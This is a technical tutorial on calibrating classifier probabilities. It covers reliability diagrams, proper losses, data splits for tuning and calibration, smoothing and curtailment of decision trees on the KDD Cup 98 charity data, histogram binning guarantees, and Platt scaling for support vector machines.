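# Calibrating classifier probabilities and tuning on the calibration set

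## Scores, probabilities and the data held out for calibration

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or borrowers who will default and borrowers who will repay. Most classifiers compute a number for each case, called its score, before naming a class. A higher score indicates that the positive class is more likely. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance, because many training methods do not ensure that scores match probabilities, and some produce scores outside the range from 0 to 1. In probability calibration, an analyst takes labelled cases on which the classifier did not train, compares their scores with their labels, and fits a function, called the calibration map, that turns a score into a probability.

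### A decision that needs a probability

Some decisions need only a ranking. A hospital with ten free beds can admit the ten patients with the highest scores without knowing what the scores mean. Prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, calls for a probability. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the American guideline of March 2026, which bases treatment on a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. At 3% to under 5%, treatment is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. At 5% or more, doctors should start treatment, and at 10% or more the statin should be a high-intensity one. The estimate comes from the PREVENT equations, which replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations.

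*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sets of equations on 193,885 members of a Californian health plan over ten years. They ranked patients practically equally well. The C statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has an event than to a random patient who has none, was 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the older equations. But the probabilities they gave were very different. The older equations gave roughly 40,000 people a risk of 10% or more, with an average of 16.8%, but only 8.0% of them had an event. PREVENT gave 9,080 people a risk of 10% or more, with an average of 12.0%, and 11.6% of them had an event. A doctor who prescribed high-intensity statins at a risk of 10% or more would have treated more than four times as many people using the older equations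 as using PREVENT.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar result from Britain, where two heart-risk models were tested on two million patients. The model that ranked patients marginally better (0.776 against 0.771) overestimated their risk. At the 20% threshold then in use, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for intervention, while the well-calibrated model selected 110.

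Statin use complicates the Californian result. Almost half of the patients filled a statin prescription during the ten years, and statins lower the event rate. Among those who never filled one, PREVENT underestimated the risk. In its top band it predicted that 12.1% would have an event, and 17.5% did. The older equations predicted 17.0% in their own top band, against 13.3% observed. Some of PREVENT's underestimate may come from how the study sorted patients, since it counted someone who had a heart attack before any prescription as untreated. Even so, a model is calibrated for a particular population under particular conditions, and a doctor deciding whether to start a statin wants to know the risk without one.

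Where does a threshold come from? Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, derives it from costs. Suppose a false alarm costs a, a missed positive costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on a case with probability p then costs (1 − p)a on average, and leaving it alone costs pb. Acting is cheaper once

p > a / (a + b).

If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. By the same formula, a threshold of 5% implies that missing a patient is 19 times as bad as prescribing needlessly (a crude reading, since statins prevent only some events). If these relative harms change, only the threshold has to change. All this assumes that p is a real probability. If the scale of p shifts, the same threshold selects different people. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026)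 cites a projection that switching to PREVENT at the old threshold of 7.5% would have removed about 14.3 million American adults from eligibility. The 2026 guideline made the switch but also lowered the threshold and widened the criteria in other ways, and eligibility rose.

### What "calibrated" means

Write Y for the label, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and P for the predicted probability. The predictions are calibrated when

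E[Y given P] = P,

that is, when the average of Y among the cases with prediction P equals P. Of all the cases given 0.3, three in ten should turn out positive. The definition concerns groups of cases. No single outcome can show that a forecast of 0.3 was wrong.

Meteorologists checked forecasts in this way long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier calibration*, reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bins ten percentage points wide:

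| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Here the points from 40% upwards lie above the diagonal, so at those forecasts it rained more often than the forecaster expected. Expected calibration error is the average distance between forecast and observed rate, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here it is about 0.05 if every forecast sits in the middle of its bin. The faults of this measure matter later, when large benchmarks rely on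 it.

With 15 forecasts in a bin, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the gap in the 40–49% bin. Rain followed 35 of the 52 forecasts of 40% or more, when about 31 were expected, and chance could easily account for the difference. Wider bins would give steadier rates, but they would also hide differences between the forecasts inside them. A hundred or so cases are enough to draw a reliability diagram, but too few to trust its details. Fitting a calibration map to so few cases has the same problem.

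Two common errors are overconfidence and underconfidence. An overconfident classifier gives scores that are too extreme for how well it separates the classes, so calibration moves the probabilities towards the middle. An underconfident classifier gives scores that are too close to the middle, so calibration spreads them out.

### Proper losses

A reliability diagram needs bins. A loss function does not: it charges each forecast a penalty once the label is known, and the average penalty over many cases measures the forecasts. The Brier loss is the squared difference between forecast and label, (P − Y)². The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurred, so −ln P if the event happens and −ln(1 − P) if it does not. (Silva Filho and colleagues add up the squared differences over all the classes, as Brier did in 1950, which doubles the figure when there are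 two.)

Both losses are proper, which means that the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability. Take an event whose true probability is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21,

and a forecast of 0.9 has

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q. The expected log loss is also smallest at p = q, as setting its derivative to zero shows. For example, when q = 0.7, the expected log loss is about 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9.

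Accuracy does not distinguish these forecasts, because with a threshold of 0.5 both predict that the event will happen and both are right 70% of the time. The absolute difference between forecast and label, unlike the squared difference, is misleading. Its expected value for the same event is 0.42 at a forecast of 0.7 and falls to 0.30 at a forecast of 1, so an analyst who minimised it would replace every probability above one half with 1.

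The same forecast minimizes both the expected Brier loss and the expected log loss, but the two losses grow at different rates as the forecast moves away from it. If the forecast for the 0.7 event rises to 0.99, the expected Brier loss rises to 0.29, while the expected log loss more than doubles, to 1.39. At a forecast of 1, the expected log loss is infinite because the event sometimes doesn't happen. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average log loss, and a calibration map that outputs exact zeros and ones can make it infinite.

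A low loss has two sources. Let C stand for E[Y given P], the rate at which positives actually occur among cases with prediction P. The Brier loss then splits exactly:

average of (P − Y)² = average of (P − C)² + average of C(1 − C).

The first average on the right is the calibration error, the part of the loss that the best possible calibration map would remove. The second is the refinement error, which is small when the predictions sort the cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. Every proper loss splits this way, each with its own measure of the distance between P and C. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that the refinement error always equals the loss that remains after the best recalibration.

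A hundred cases are enough to see the split at work. Half of them belong to a group in which 40 of 50 are positive, the other half to a group in which 10 of 50 are. Three models give the following forecasts:

| Model | Forecast, first group | Forecast, second group | Brier loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 |
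| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |

Models A and B rank the cases identically, so they score the same on any measure of ranking, but they can still lead to different decisions. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.9. Model A's forecasts never reach it, so a user who follows them misses all 50 positives, for a total loss of 50. A user who follows model B acts on the whole first group, which includes ten negatives, and misses ten positives in the second group, for a total loss of 90 + 10 = 100.

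Model C is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell cases apart, because it gives every case the overall rate. It has the highest Brier loss of the three models. Model B has a lower loss than C but is worse calibrated, so a lower Brier loss does not by itself indicate better calibration. *Probability calibration*, from the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives the same caution. B is easy to correct with a calibration map that sends 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.05 to 0.20, which turns it into model A. No map can make C distinguish between the groups, because all its cases have the same score.

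In less tidy examples, refinement error is often most of the loss. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a three-class case with a Brier loss of 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. A perfect calibration map would leave almost three quarters of that loss. Reducing the rest requires a better classifier, which depends on training and tuning.

### Three things to learn, and the data for each

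Producing calibrated probabilities from labelled data involves learning three things: the classifier's parameters, its hyperparameters and a calibration map. The training algorithm sets the parameters, such as the weights of a logistic regression or the splits of a decision tree, using the part of the data called the proper training set. Hyperparameters are settings that must be fixed before training begins, such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), the level to which a tree is pruned, or a neural network's learning rate. The calibration map is learned last, when the classifier no longer changes. *CalArena*, a benchmark from 2026, defines calibration after training in the usual modern way, as learning a function on held-out cases that takes only the frozen classifier's predictions as input. Because the function does not use the features of a case, the same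 procedure fits any classifier.

The proper training set is poorly suited to choosing hyperparameters. Less regularisation or pruning nearly always improves the fit to the training cases, so selecting the setting with the lowest training loss would favour the loosest one, whether or not it helped with new cases. The usual practice is to train the classifier once for each candidate setting and compare the resulting classifiers on held-out cases using a proper loss.

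A calibration map fitted to training scores is wrong for a related reason. Consider a classifier that gives every case the label of the most similar case in its training set. Each training case is most similar to itself, so its score is always 0 or 1 and always correct. Suppose the features are pure noise and half of all cases are positive. Half of the new cases with a score of 1 will then be positive, so the correct probability is 0.5, but a map fitted to the training scores would convert a score of 1 to a probability of 1. Real classifiers memorise less than this, but the error goes in the same direction. The scikit-learn guide explains that a classifier performs better on its own training data than on new data, so a map fitted to the training data pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should.

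The harm from reusing the training data for calibration depends on how much the classifier has memorised. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies a map that replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin. Fitting this map on the training data gives steadier rates because the training set is larger. The paper's theorem bounds the resulting bias using a quantity that measures how strongly the classifier's predictions depend on the particular cases it trained on. When that quantity is small, reuse does not worsen the order of the bias, meaning the rate at which it shrinks as data accumulate. Reuse may therefore do little harm with a rigid model that has few parameters, but an analyst can't assume the same of a flexible model.

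The standard practice is therefore to divide the data into three parts: a proper training set for fitting the classifier, a calibration set for fitting the calibration map, and a test set, left untouched until the end, for computing the reported figures. Using the test set to make any choice would make those figures unreliable, for the same reason that training scores are unreliable. The proportions vary. In a calibration experiment with ensembles of trees, *RCProb* (2026) builds the models on 60% of the cases, divides the rest equally between the calibration and test sets, and repeats the split five times.

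Cross-validation avoids giving up so many training cases. The scikit-learn library divides the data into k parts, trains a classifier on all but one of them, and fits a calibration map to its scores on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the probabilities from the k pairs of classifier and map. Each map is fitted only to scores for cases that its classifier did not train on. This method requires k rounds of training and k models to keep. A variant that keeps only one classifier pools the held-out scores, fits one map to them, and applies it to a classifier trained on all the data. That classifier differs slightly from those that produced the scores, so the variant relies on them behaving alike.

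The three-way division has no separate set for tuning hyperparameters. A fourth set would be the cautious choice, but few people can spare the data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as common practice to take a single calibration set out of the training data for "any hyperparameter tuning or post-hoc calibration". The experiments in *Calibration in One Go* (2026) do this with image classifiers, using one held-out set both to choose which version of the network to keep and to fit the calibration map. On three of the datasets, that set is between 5% and 20% of the original training images. On 196 tabular datasets, Berta and colleagues use 64% of the cases for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They use the validation set to decide when to stop training, to choose among 30 hyperparameter settings, and to fit the calibration map.

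The smallest of those datasets have about 1,000 cases, which leaves 160 for all three jobs. That is plenty for a coarse choice. If models A and B from the table above were two candidate settings, A would have the lower Brier loss on 160 random cases about 99 times in 100. But neighbouring values of a regularisation strength usually differ by much less, and with 30 candidates the winner is likely to be one that happened to suit those particular cases. Its scores on them will then look a little better than its scores on new cases, and a calibration map fitted to the same cases will reflect that chance advantage. This is a weaker form of the error that comes from using training scores, because choosing among 30 settings can fit far less noise than training thousands of parameters can.

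Splitting the 160 cases in two removes this bias but adds noise. Each half has 80 cases, so the random error of any average over them is about 40% larger. Tuning may then select a worse classifier, and the added error in the calibration map may exceed the distortion from using the same cases twice. Berta and colleagues did not make this split, and they report noisier and less clear results on their small datasets, though small datasets would be noisy either way. Which error is larger depends on the classifier, the number of settings compared, the flexibility of the calibration map and the number of cases, so finding out takes experiments.

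## Decision trees and naive Bayes on a charity mailing list

In an early experiment, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001, *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*) compared ten ways of getting probabilities from decision trees and naive Bayes, two kinds of classifier whose raw scores are poor probability estimates. They used 95,412 labelled cases for training and another 96,367 for testing, and measured the results partly in dollars.

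### Whom to write to

The data came from the KDD Cup, a 1998 data-mining contest. According to the *Documentation to Accompany KDD-CUP-98* (1998), the Paralyzed Veterans of America, a charity for veterans with spinal cord injuries or disease, wrote to 3.5 million past donors in June 1997. The contest covered the 191,779 "lapsed" donors among them, who had last given 13 to 24 months earlier. About 5.1% of these gave again, 4,843 in the training set and 4,873 in the test set. Their average gift was about $15.62, and each mailing cost $0.68.

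Writing to someone is worthwhile if the expected gift exceeds the cost. If y is the amount a person would give, supposing they give at all, the rule is to write when

P(donate) > 0.68 / y.

The threshold again depends on the costs. A wasted letter costs $0.68, and missing a donor who would give y dollars costs y − 0.68. Someone likely to give $5 is worth a letter only if their probability of responding is above 13.6%, while 1.4% is enough for someone likely to give $50. Because the threshold differs from person to person, the charity can't choose whom to write to by ranking people by probability alone. Such a ranking would also favour small gifts, because the charity had found that the people most likely to respond often gave less.

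Zadrozny and Elkan also had to estimate the donation amounts. They used a linear regression described in a companion report, *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, and kept the same estimates for every method, so any difference in profit between two methods comes from their probabilities.

### Why the raw scores are too extreme

The decision trees came from C4.5, a standard program of the time. It splits the training cases by the value of one feature, then keeps splitting the resulting groups, choosing at each step the feature that best separates donors from non-donors. The final groups are called leaves. If a leaf contains n training cases and k of them are donors, every new case that reaches the leaf gets the score k/n.

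These frequencies are biased towards 0 and 1 because C4.5 looks for leaves that are nearly all of one class. If nothing in the records predicted giving, and someone divided the training set at random into groups of four, about a dozen groups would still contain three or four donors. C4.5 searches for groups like these and then gives a score of 0.75 or 1 to anyone who later falls into one.

The frequencies are also unreliable when leaves are small, even without any search. Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, describe a leaf with five training cases, all positive. Its score is 1, a strong conclusion to draw from five cases. Margineantu and Dietterich, in *Improved Class Probability Estimates from Decision Tree Models*, add that a tree gives every case in a leaf the same score. If a leaf holds 100 patients with a blood pressure above 160, and 90 of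 them have heart disease, a patient at 161 and a patient at 250 both score 0.9.

Naive Bayes goes wrong differently, by counting the same evidence more than once when features are correlated. It starts from the overall odds of giving and, for each feature, multiplies them by how many times more common the person's value is among donors than among non-donors. The result is correct if the features are independent within each class, but usually they are not.

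For example, if 5% of people on the list donate, the odds of donating are 1 to 19. A feature three times as common among donors as among non-donors raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 13.6%. If the records hold a second feature that carries exactly the same information, naive Bayes multiplies by three again and reaches 9 to 19, or 32%. With five copies it reaches 93%, although the true probability is still 13.6%. Repeated evidence against giving pushes the score towards 0 in the same way. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence of this effect in text classification, where the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer because an added word does not always add information.

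Double counting distorts the order of the scores less than their values, and Zadrozny and Elkan found that naive Bayes ranked the donors very well. Domingos and Pazzani showed in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* that its yes-or-no classifications can also be the best possible even when its probabilities are wrong.

### Smoothing and curtailment

Smoothing moves each leaf's frequency towards the overall rate b:

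p = (k + bm) / (n + m).

The formula in effect adds m imaginary cases to the leaf, a fraction b of which are donors. With b = 0.05 and m = 200, it adds 200 cases, 10 of them donors. A leaf with 3 donors out of 4 then falls from 0.75 to 13/204, or about 0.064. A leaf with 300 donors out of 400 has the same raw score but falls only to 310/600, or about 0.52, because it has 100 times as many cases. A calibration map that takes only the raw score as input would give both leaves the same probability.

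An older formula, the Laplace correction, is (k + 1)/(n + 2) for two classes. It moves estimates towards one half, which suits problems with equally common classes. In the charity data, only about one person in twenty gave, so one half is the wrong target, and the correction improved the raw scores much less than smoothing did. A leaf with no donors among 4 cases gets 1/6, or 17%, which is more than three times the overall rate. It is also far above the 4.4% needed to justify writing to someone who would give the average amount. Smoothing with m = 200 gives the same leaf 4.9%.

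Zadrozny and Elkan chose m by a rule of thumb rather than tuning it on held-out data, although earlier work had suggested cross-validation. The rule was that bm should be about 10, so that a leaf with fewer than about ten donors has little influence on its own estimate. They report that the effect was similar over a wide range of m, probably because the formula moves a small leaf's estimate far from its raw frequency even when m changes considerably. For the leaf with 3 donors out of 4, halving m to 100 gives 0.077 and doubling it to 400 gives 0.057, compared with a raw frequency of 0.75.

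The overall rate is a crude substitute for a small leaf's own frequency, since the groups just above the leaf in the tree are more like it. Curtailment, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced, uses those groups. A new case descends the tree until the next node on its path has fewer than v training cases, then takes the frequency of the node above. In their tree, one node had 30 training cases, 15 of them donors, and its parent had 11,667 cases, 616 of them donors. With v = 200, people who would have gone to the small node stop at the parent and get 5.3% instead of a score based on at most 30 people. Cases that go to the parent's other branch, which has 11,637 training cases, continue down the tree, whereas ordinary pruning would have removed both branches or neither.

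The threshold v came from the same rule of thumb, which sets bv to about 10. At a rate of 5%, a node with 200 cases has a random error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimates are still rough. Values of v from 100 to 400 gave similar results in informal trials.

Curtailment removes small groups but leaves some of the bias from searching for pure groups, so Zadrozny and Elkan also smoothed the curtailed tree's frequencies. Raw scores on the test set ranged from 0 to 1. Curtailment alone narrowed the range to 0.0045 to 0.1699, and smoothing alone narrowed it to 0.0224 to 0.1018.

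### What happens when accuracy chooses the tree

The usual treatment for small leaves was pruning, which removes branches from a large tree when they do not seem to improve accuracy. On the charity data, C4.5's pruning reduced the tree to a single leaf. That tree predicts that nobody will give, which is correct about 95% of the time.

To improve on this accuracy, a tree would need a group in which more than half the people give. In the curtailed tree, no group of 200 or more people had a giving rate above 17%. Separating a group with a 17% rate from one with a 1% rate is very useful for deciding whom to write to, but the tree predicts "no gift" for both, so the split doesn't improve accuracy and pruning removes it.

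Provost and Domingos show that this can happen even when the classes are equally common and data are plentiful. They generated 100,000 cases with one feature, which followed a bell curve around a different average in each class. The most accurate tree needs only one split, halfway between the averages. C4.5 with pruning found that split and gave nearly all cases on the same side the same probability, however far they were from it. Without pruning, the tree's probabilities were close to the true ones. They argue that pruning removes real distinctions that change a probability without changing the predicted class, along with false distinctions that came from chance patterns in the training data.

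Some pruning methods measure accuracy on held-out cases. This protects against chance patterns, but the tree can still lose real distinctions because accuracy is the wrong criterion. In the charity experiment, all the smoothed and curtailed probabilities were below 0.5, so at the usual threshold they had the same accuracy as the single leaf. An analyst could not have used accuracy to choose among them, or to see that any of them was better than predicting zero for everyone.

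### Binning, and the results of all the methods

For naive Bayes, Zadrozny and Elkan used histogram binning. They sorted the training cases by score and divided them into ten bins of equal size, about 9,540 people each. A new case's estimated probability is the proportion of donors in the bin where its score falls. At this bin size, the random error of a proportion near 5% is only about 0.2 percentage points. They chose ten bins because a small number keeps this error low, and they report no trials of other numbers. However, the method can return only ten different probabilities, and it loses the ranking within each bin.

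The table gives the main results. The squared error sums over both classes, so it is twice the Brier loss defined earlier. The log loss uses base-2 logarithms.

| Method | Squared error, training | Squared error, test | Log loss, test | Profit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 without pruning | 0.08789 | 0.10211 | infinite | $10,538 |
| C4.5 with Laplace correction | 0.08950 | 0.10090 | 0.29705 | $12,601 |
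| C4.5 with smoothing | 0.09510 | 0.09557 | 0.28529 | $13,897 |
| C4.5 with curtailment | 0.09508 | 0.09535 | 0.28439 | $14,190 |
| C4.5 with both | 0.09516 | 0.09525 | 0.28352 | $14,741 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.10089 | 0.10111 | 0.30400 | $9,531 |
| Naive Bayes with binning | 0.09546 | 0.09528 | 0.28365 | $14,642 |
| Overall rate for everyone | 0.09636 | 0.09602 | 0.28880 | $12,252 |
| Zero for everyone | 0.10151 | 0.10113 | infinite | $0 |

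The unpruned tree has the lowest training error in the table and the highest test error. On the test set, it did worse than a forecast of zero for everyone, and its log loss is infinite because it assigned a probability of zero to some people who donated. Its profit on the training set was $24,212, more than twice its profit on the test set. With curtailment, the training and test errors are nearly equal.

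The naive Bayes results separate the effect of calibration from that of ranking more clearly than the tree results do. Binning can create ties but never reverses the order of two people, so the rise in profit from $9,531 to $14,642 can't have come from better ranking. Without binning, using the classifier earned less than writing to everyone, which earned $10,560. Smoothing and curtailment, the methods used on the trees, can change the order of people, so part of their benefit may come from better ranking.

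Using the overall rate of 5.1% as each person's probability earned $12,252. At that probability, the mailing rule selects only people with an expected gift above about $13.40, rather than everyone. Zadrozny and Elkan list the pruned tree as a forecast of zero, with a profit of $0. Its single leaf could equally have predicted the overall rate, but the tree still would not have distinguished one person from another.

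The better methods have nearly the same squared error. Smoothed curtailment's is only 0.8% lower than that of predicting the overall rate for everyone, though its profit is 20% higher. Most of the squared error is refinement error, and no method here removes much of it. If a person's true probability is 3% and the forecast is 5%, the expected squared error rises by only 0.0008. But if the person would give the average amount, that mistake is enough to make the charity send a letter at a loss. Small differences in squared error can therefore matter when the probabilities are close to the decision threshold.

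Profit is also a noisy measure. Even if every gift were average, chance variation in the number of donors would move the profit from mailing everyone by about $1,060 in either direction. Comparing methods on the same people cancels some of this noise. The $99 gap between smoothed curtailment and binned naive Bayes is still too small to show which is better, since one large gift could reverse it (the largest in the test set was $500). The $5,111 gained by binning is much harder to attribute to chance.

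The best profit was higher than the contest winner's, and the median entry had earned $10,720. The comparison somewhat favors the later work, because the contestants entered before the test labels were public, while Zadrozny and Elkan worked afterwards and based their seven features on a winning entry from 1999.

Two other changes to the trees helped little or not at all. A different splitting criterion, which tends to produce smaller trees, raised the test error to 0.10424. Averaging 100 curtailed trees, each grown on a resampled training set, lowered the error only from 0.09535 for a single curtailed tree to 0.09515.

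Results from a single training and test set can be misleading, so Zadrozny and Elkan repeated the comparison on data from another contest, CoIL, where about 6% of cases were positive. Binning lowered the test error of naive Bayes from 0.13409 to 0.10742, the best result. Curtailment lowered the unpruned tree's error from 0.11420 to 0.10839, and adding smoothing made no real difference (0.10844). The Laplace correction raised the tree's error slightly, to 0.11548. Other values of m and v did not change the order of the methods. However, positives are rare in both datasets, and Zadrozny and Elkan left balanced and small datasets for later work.

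### Using the same cases twice

None of these methods used a calibration set. Smoothing and curtailment adjust the tree's own training frequencies. Binning needs labelled cases that the classifier has scored, and Zadrozny and Elkan say that for most classifiers these should be separate from the training data. They considered separate subsets "not necessary" for naive Bayes and used the entire training set both to train the classifier and to fill the bins.

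They give no argument for the exception, but their figures support it. The squared error of naive Bayes was 0.10089 on the training set and 0.10111 on the test set, so its scores were related to outcomes in nearly the same way on both. With seven features and a simple form, the classifier had little capacity to memorise 95,412 people. Binning the training scores of the unpruned tree would have failed, because each leaf's score exactly matches the labels of its own training cases.

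*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) still follows this practice. It corrects overconfident naive Bayes probabilities with beta calibration, which uses a three-parameter curve. It fits the curve to predictions on the training folds of a cross-validation and tests the result on the held-out folds. This test is fair, but as in the charity study, the curve's accuracy depends on the classifier behaving similarly on training cases and new ones.

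Histogram binning also uses data twice, since the same cases set both the bin edges and each bin's rate. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that this is safe when the classifier was trained on other data. The edges depend only on the scores, and once they are fixed, the cases between two edges behave like fresh random draws from that range of scores. Tree splits lack this protection because the program uses the labels to choose them.

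Their theorem also shows how many cases binning needs. With n calibration cases and B equal bins, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that every bin's rate is within

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) )

of the truth, with n/B rounded down. (The original version of the method needs a small extra allowance, because it also counts the cases that lie on the edges.) With ten bins and α = 0.1, 2,900 cases are enough to guarantee an error below 0.1. The bound is cautious because it covers every possible distribution of the data.

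Setting aside half the cases to choose the bin edges would waste data. Gupta and Ramdas tested this on credit-card defaults with ten bins and 1,000 calibration cases. When they used all the cases both to choose the edges and to estimate each bin's probability, about 79% of test cases received a probability within 0.05 of the observed rate, compared with 63% when they split the cases in half.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest about five bins for 1,000 calibration cases, about ten for 5,000, and about 22 for 20,000. With the 160 cases left for calibration in the smallest datasets of the previous section, ten bins would hold 16 cases each, and the formula gives an error of up to 0.42. If nothing is known about the data, they consider a single bin reasonable for around 150 cases, which gives every case the overall rate.

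## Fitting a sigmoid to support vector machine scores

Histogram binning estimates a separate rate for every bin, so it needs hundreds of calibration cases or more. A smooth curve with two parameters can work with far fewer, because every case helps determine both parameters. But its probabilities will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape. The best-known method of this kind, Platt scaling, comes from Platt's *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999). Support vector machines were popular classifiers at the time, and their scores can be any number, positive or negative.

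### What the score measures

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, which in the simplest version is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The score is proportional to a case's distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Curved boundaries require a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The score is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the case's similarities to the training cases.

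Training sets the scale of the scores. With y = +1 for a positive case and y = −1 for a negative one, it minimises the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − ys),

plus a penalty that keeps the boundary simple. A positive case with a score of −2 costs 3, one with a score of 0.5 costs 0.5, and one with a score of 1 or more costs nothing. The region between −1 and 1 is the margin, so a case with a score of 2 lies twice as far from the boundary as the margin's edge does. That distance has no fixed relation to a probability. Where the classes barely overlap, nearly all cases with a score of 1 may be positive, and where they overlap heavily, perhaps only 70% are.

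Training a kernel classifier on the log loss instead of the hinge loss would produce probabilities directly, but Platt objected that nearly every training case would then contribute to every score. The hinge loss gives zero weight to training cases outside the margin on the correct side, so the score depends only on the remaining cases, the support vectors, and predictions take less computation. Platt therefore kept the support vector machine and added a calibration map.

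### Platt's map

The map turns a score s into the probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)),

where A is negative, so that P rises with s. Equivalently, the log-odds are a straight line in the score:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −As − B.

For example, with A = −2 and B = 0.5, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become probabilities of 0.08, 0.38 and 0.82, and a score of 0.25 becomes a probability of one half.

Platt chose this shape after looking at the distribution of scores in each class. The distributions looked roughly exponential rather than bell-shaped, with positives becoming rarer as the score fell and negatives becoming rarer as it rose. The ratio of two exponentials is another exponential, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of exactly the form above. Hastie and Tibshirani had earlier proposed fitting bell curves of equal width to the two classes and fixing the probability at one half where the score is 0.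 That left one free parameter, which Platt thought might not be enough.

A and B are the values that minimise the log loss, so fitting them is a logistic regression with the score as its only feature. The scores should come from cases outside the training data, because training leaves many support vectors with scores of exactly 1 or −1, and the scores of new cases will not cluster at those values. Platt considered holding out 30% of the data, three-fold cross-validation, and retraining the machine once for each case left out, which takes a lot of computation. *Balancing Predictive Relevance of Ligand Biochemical Activities* (2021) describes an exception that Platt allowed, which is that the training scores are often good enough for a linear machine with a strong penalty on complexity. This agrees with the earlier finding that reusing training data does less harm when the classifier is rigid.

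Platt compared this method with a kernel classifier trained on a penalised log loss, using collections of Reuters news articles and web pages, and the Adult data set, where the task is to predict income from census records. Neither method was consistently better, and their probabilities were of similar quality, so Platt's method reduced the computation needed for predictions without an obvious loss of quality.

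Adding the sigmoid also left the support vector machine's yes-or-no classifications as accurate as before, or improved them. A rising curve can't change the ranking of the cases, so any improvement must come from moving the threshold. In one experiment, the probability reached one half at a score of −0.17 instead of 0, which changed the predicted class of every case between those two scores. This shift can confuse users because a case may have a probability above one half while the machine itself classifies it as negative. scikit-learn warns of this inconsistency in its support vector classifier. In *Version 1.9* (2026), the library deprecated the classifier's built-in probability option, which ran five-fold cross-validation internally. It now directs users to its general calibration tool, in the variant that pools held-out scores and keeps one classifier.

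The log loss after fitting the sigmoid can also guide tuning. Glasmachers and Igel (2010) call it a natural objective for choosing a support vector machine's hyperparameters, both the kernel parameters and the penalty strength.

### Softened targets

Suppose a calibration set has 8 positives, all with a score of 1, and 12 negatives, all with a score of −1. If the fit uses the labels 1 and 0 as they are, no best value of A exists. A steeper curve always has a lower loss, as the table shows for B = 0:

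| Slope, −A | Average log loss | Probability at a score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.9999997 |

The fitting program stops when it reaches its step limit or when rounding error halts it, and by then the fitted sigmoid is close to a jump from 0 to 1. None of the 20 cases has a score near 0.3, so they provide no evidence for preferring a probability of 0.9999997 to one of 0.65 there. The same thing happens whenever every positive case scores higher than every negative case, which is common in small calibration sets.

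Platt's remedy was to replace the labels with slightly less extreme targets. With k₊ positives and k₋ negatives in the calibration set, the target is

(k₊ + 1) / (k₊ + 2) for a positive, and 1 / (k₋ + 2) for a negative.

These values are the Laplace correction from the previous section, applied to a group of k₊ cases that are all positive and a group of k₋ cases that are all negative. In this example, they are 9/10 = 0.90 and 1/14 ≈ 0.071. Giving the positives a probability above 0.90 now increases the loss, so a best fit exists, with A = −2.38 and B = 0.18. It gives exactly 0.90 at a score of 1, 0.071 at a score of −1, and 0.63 at a score of 0.3.

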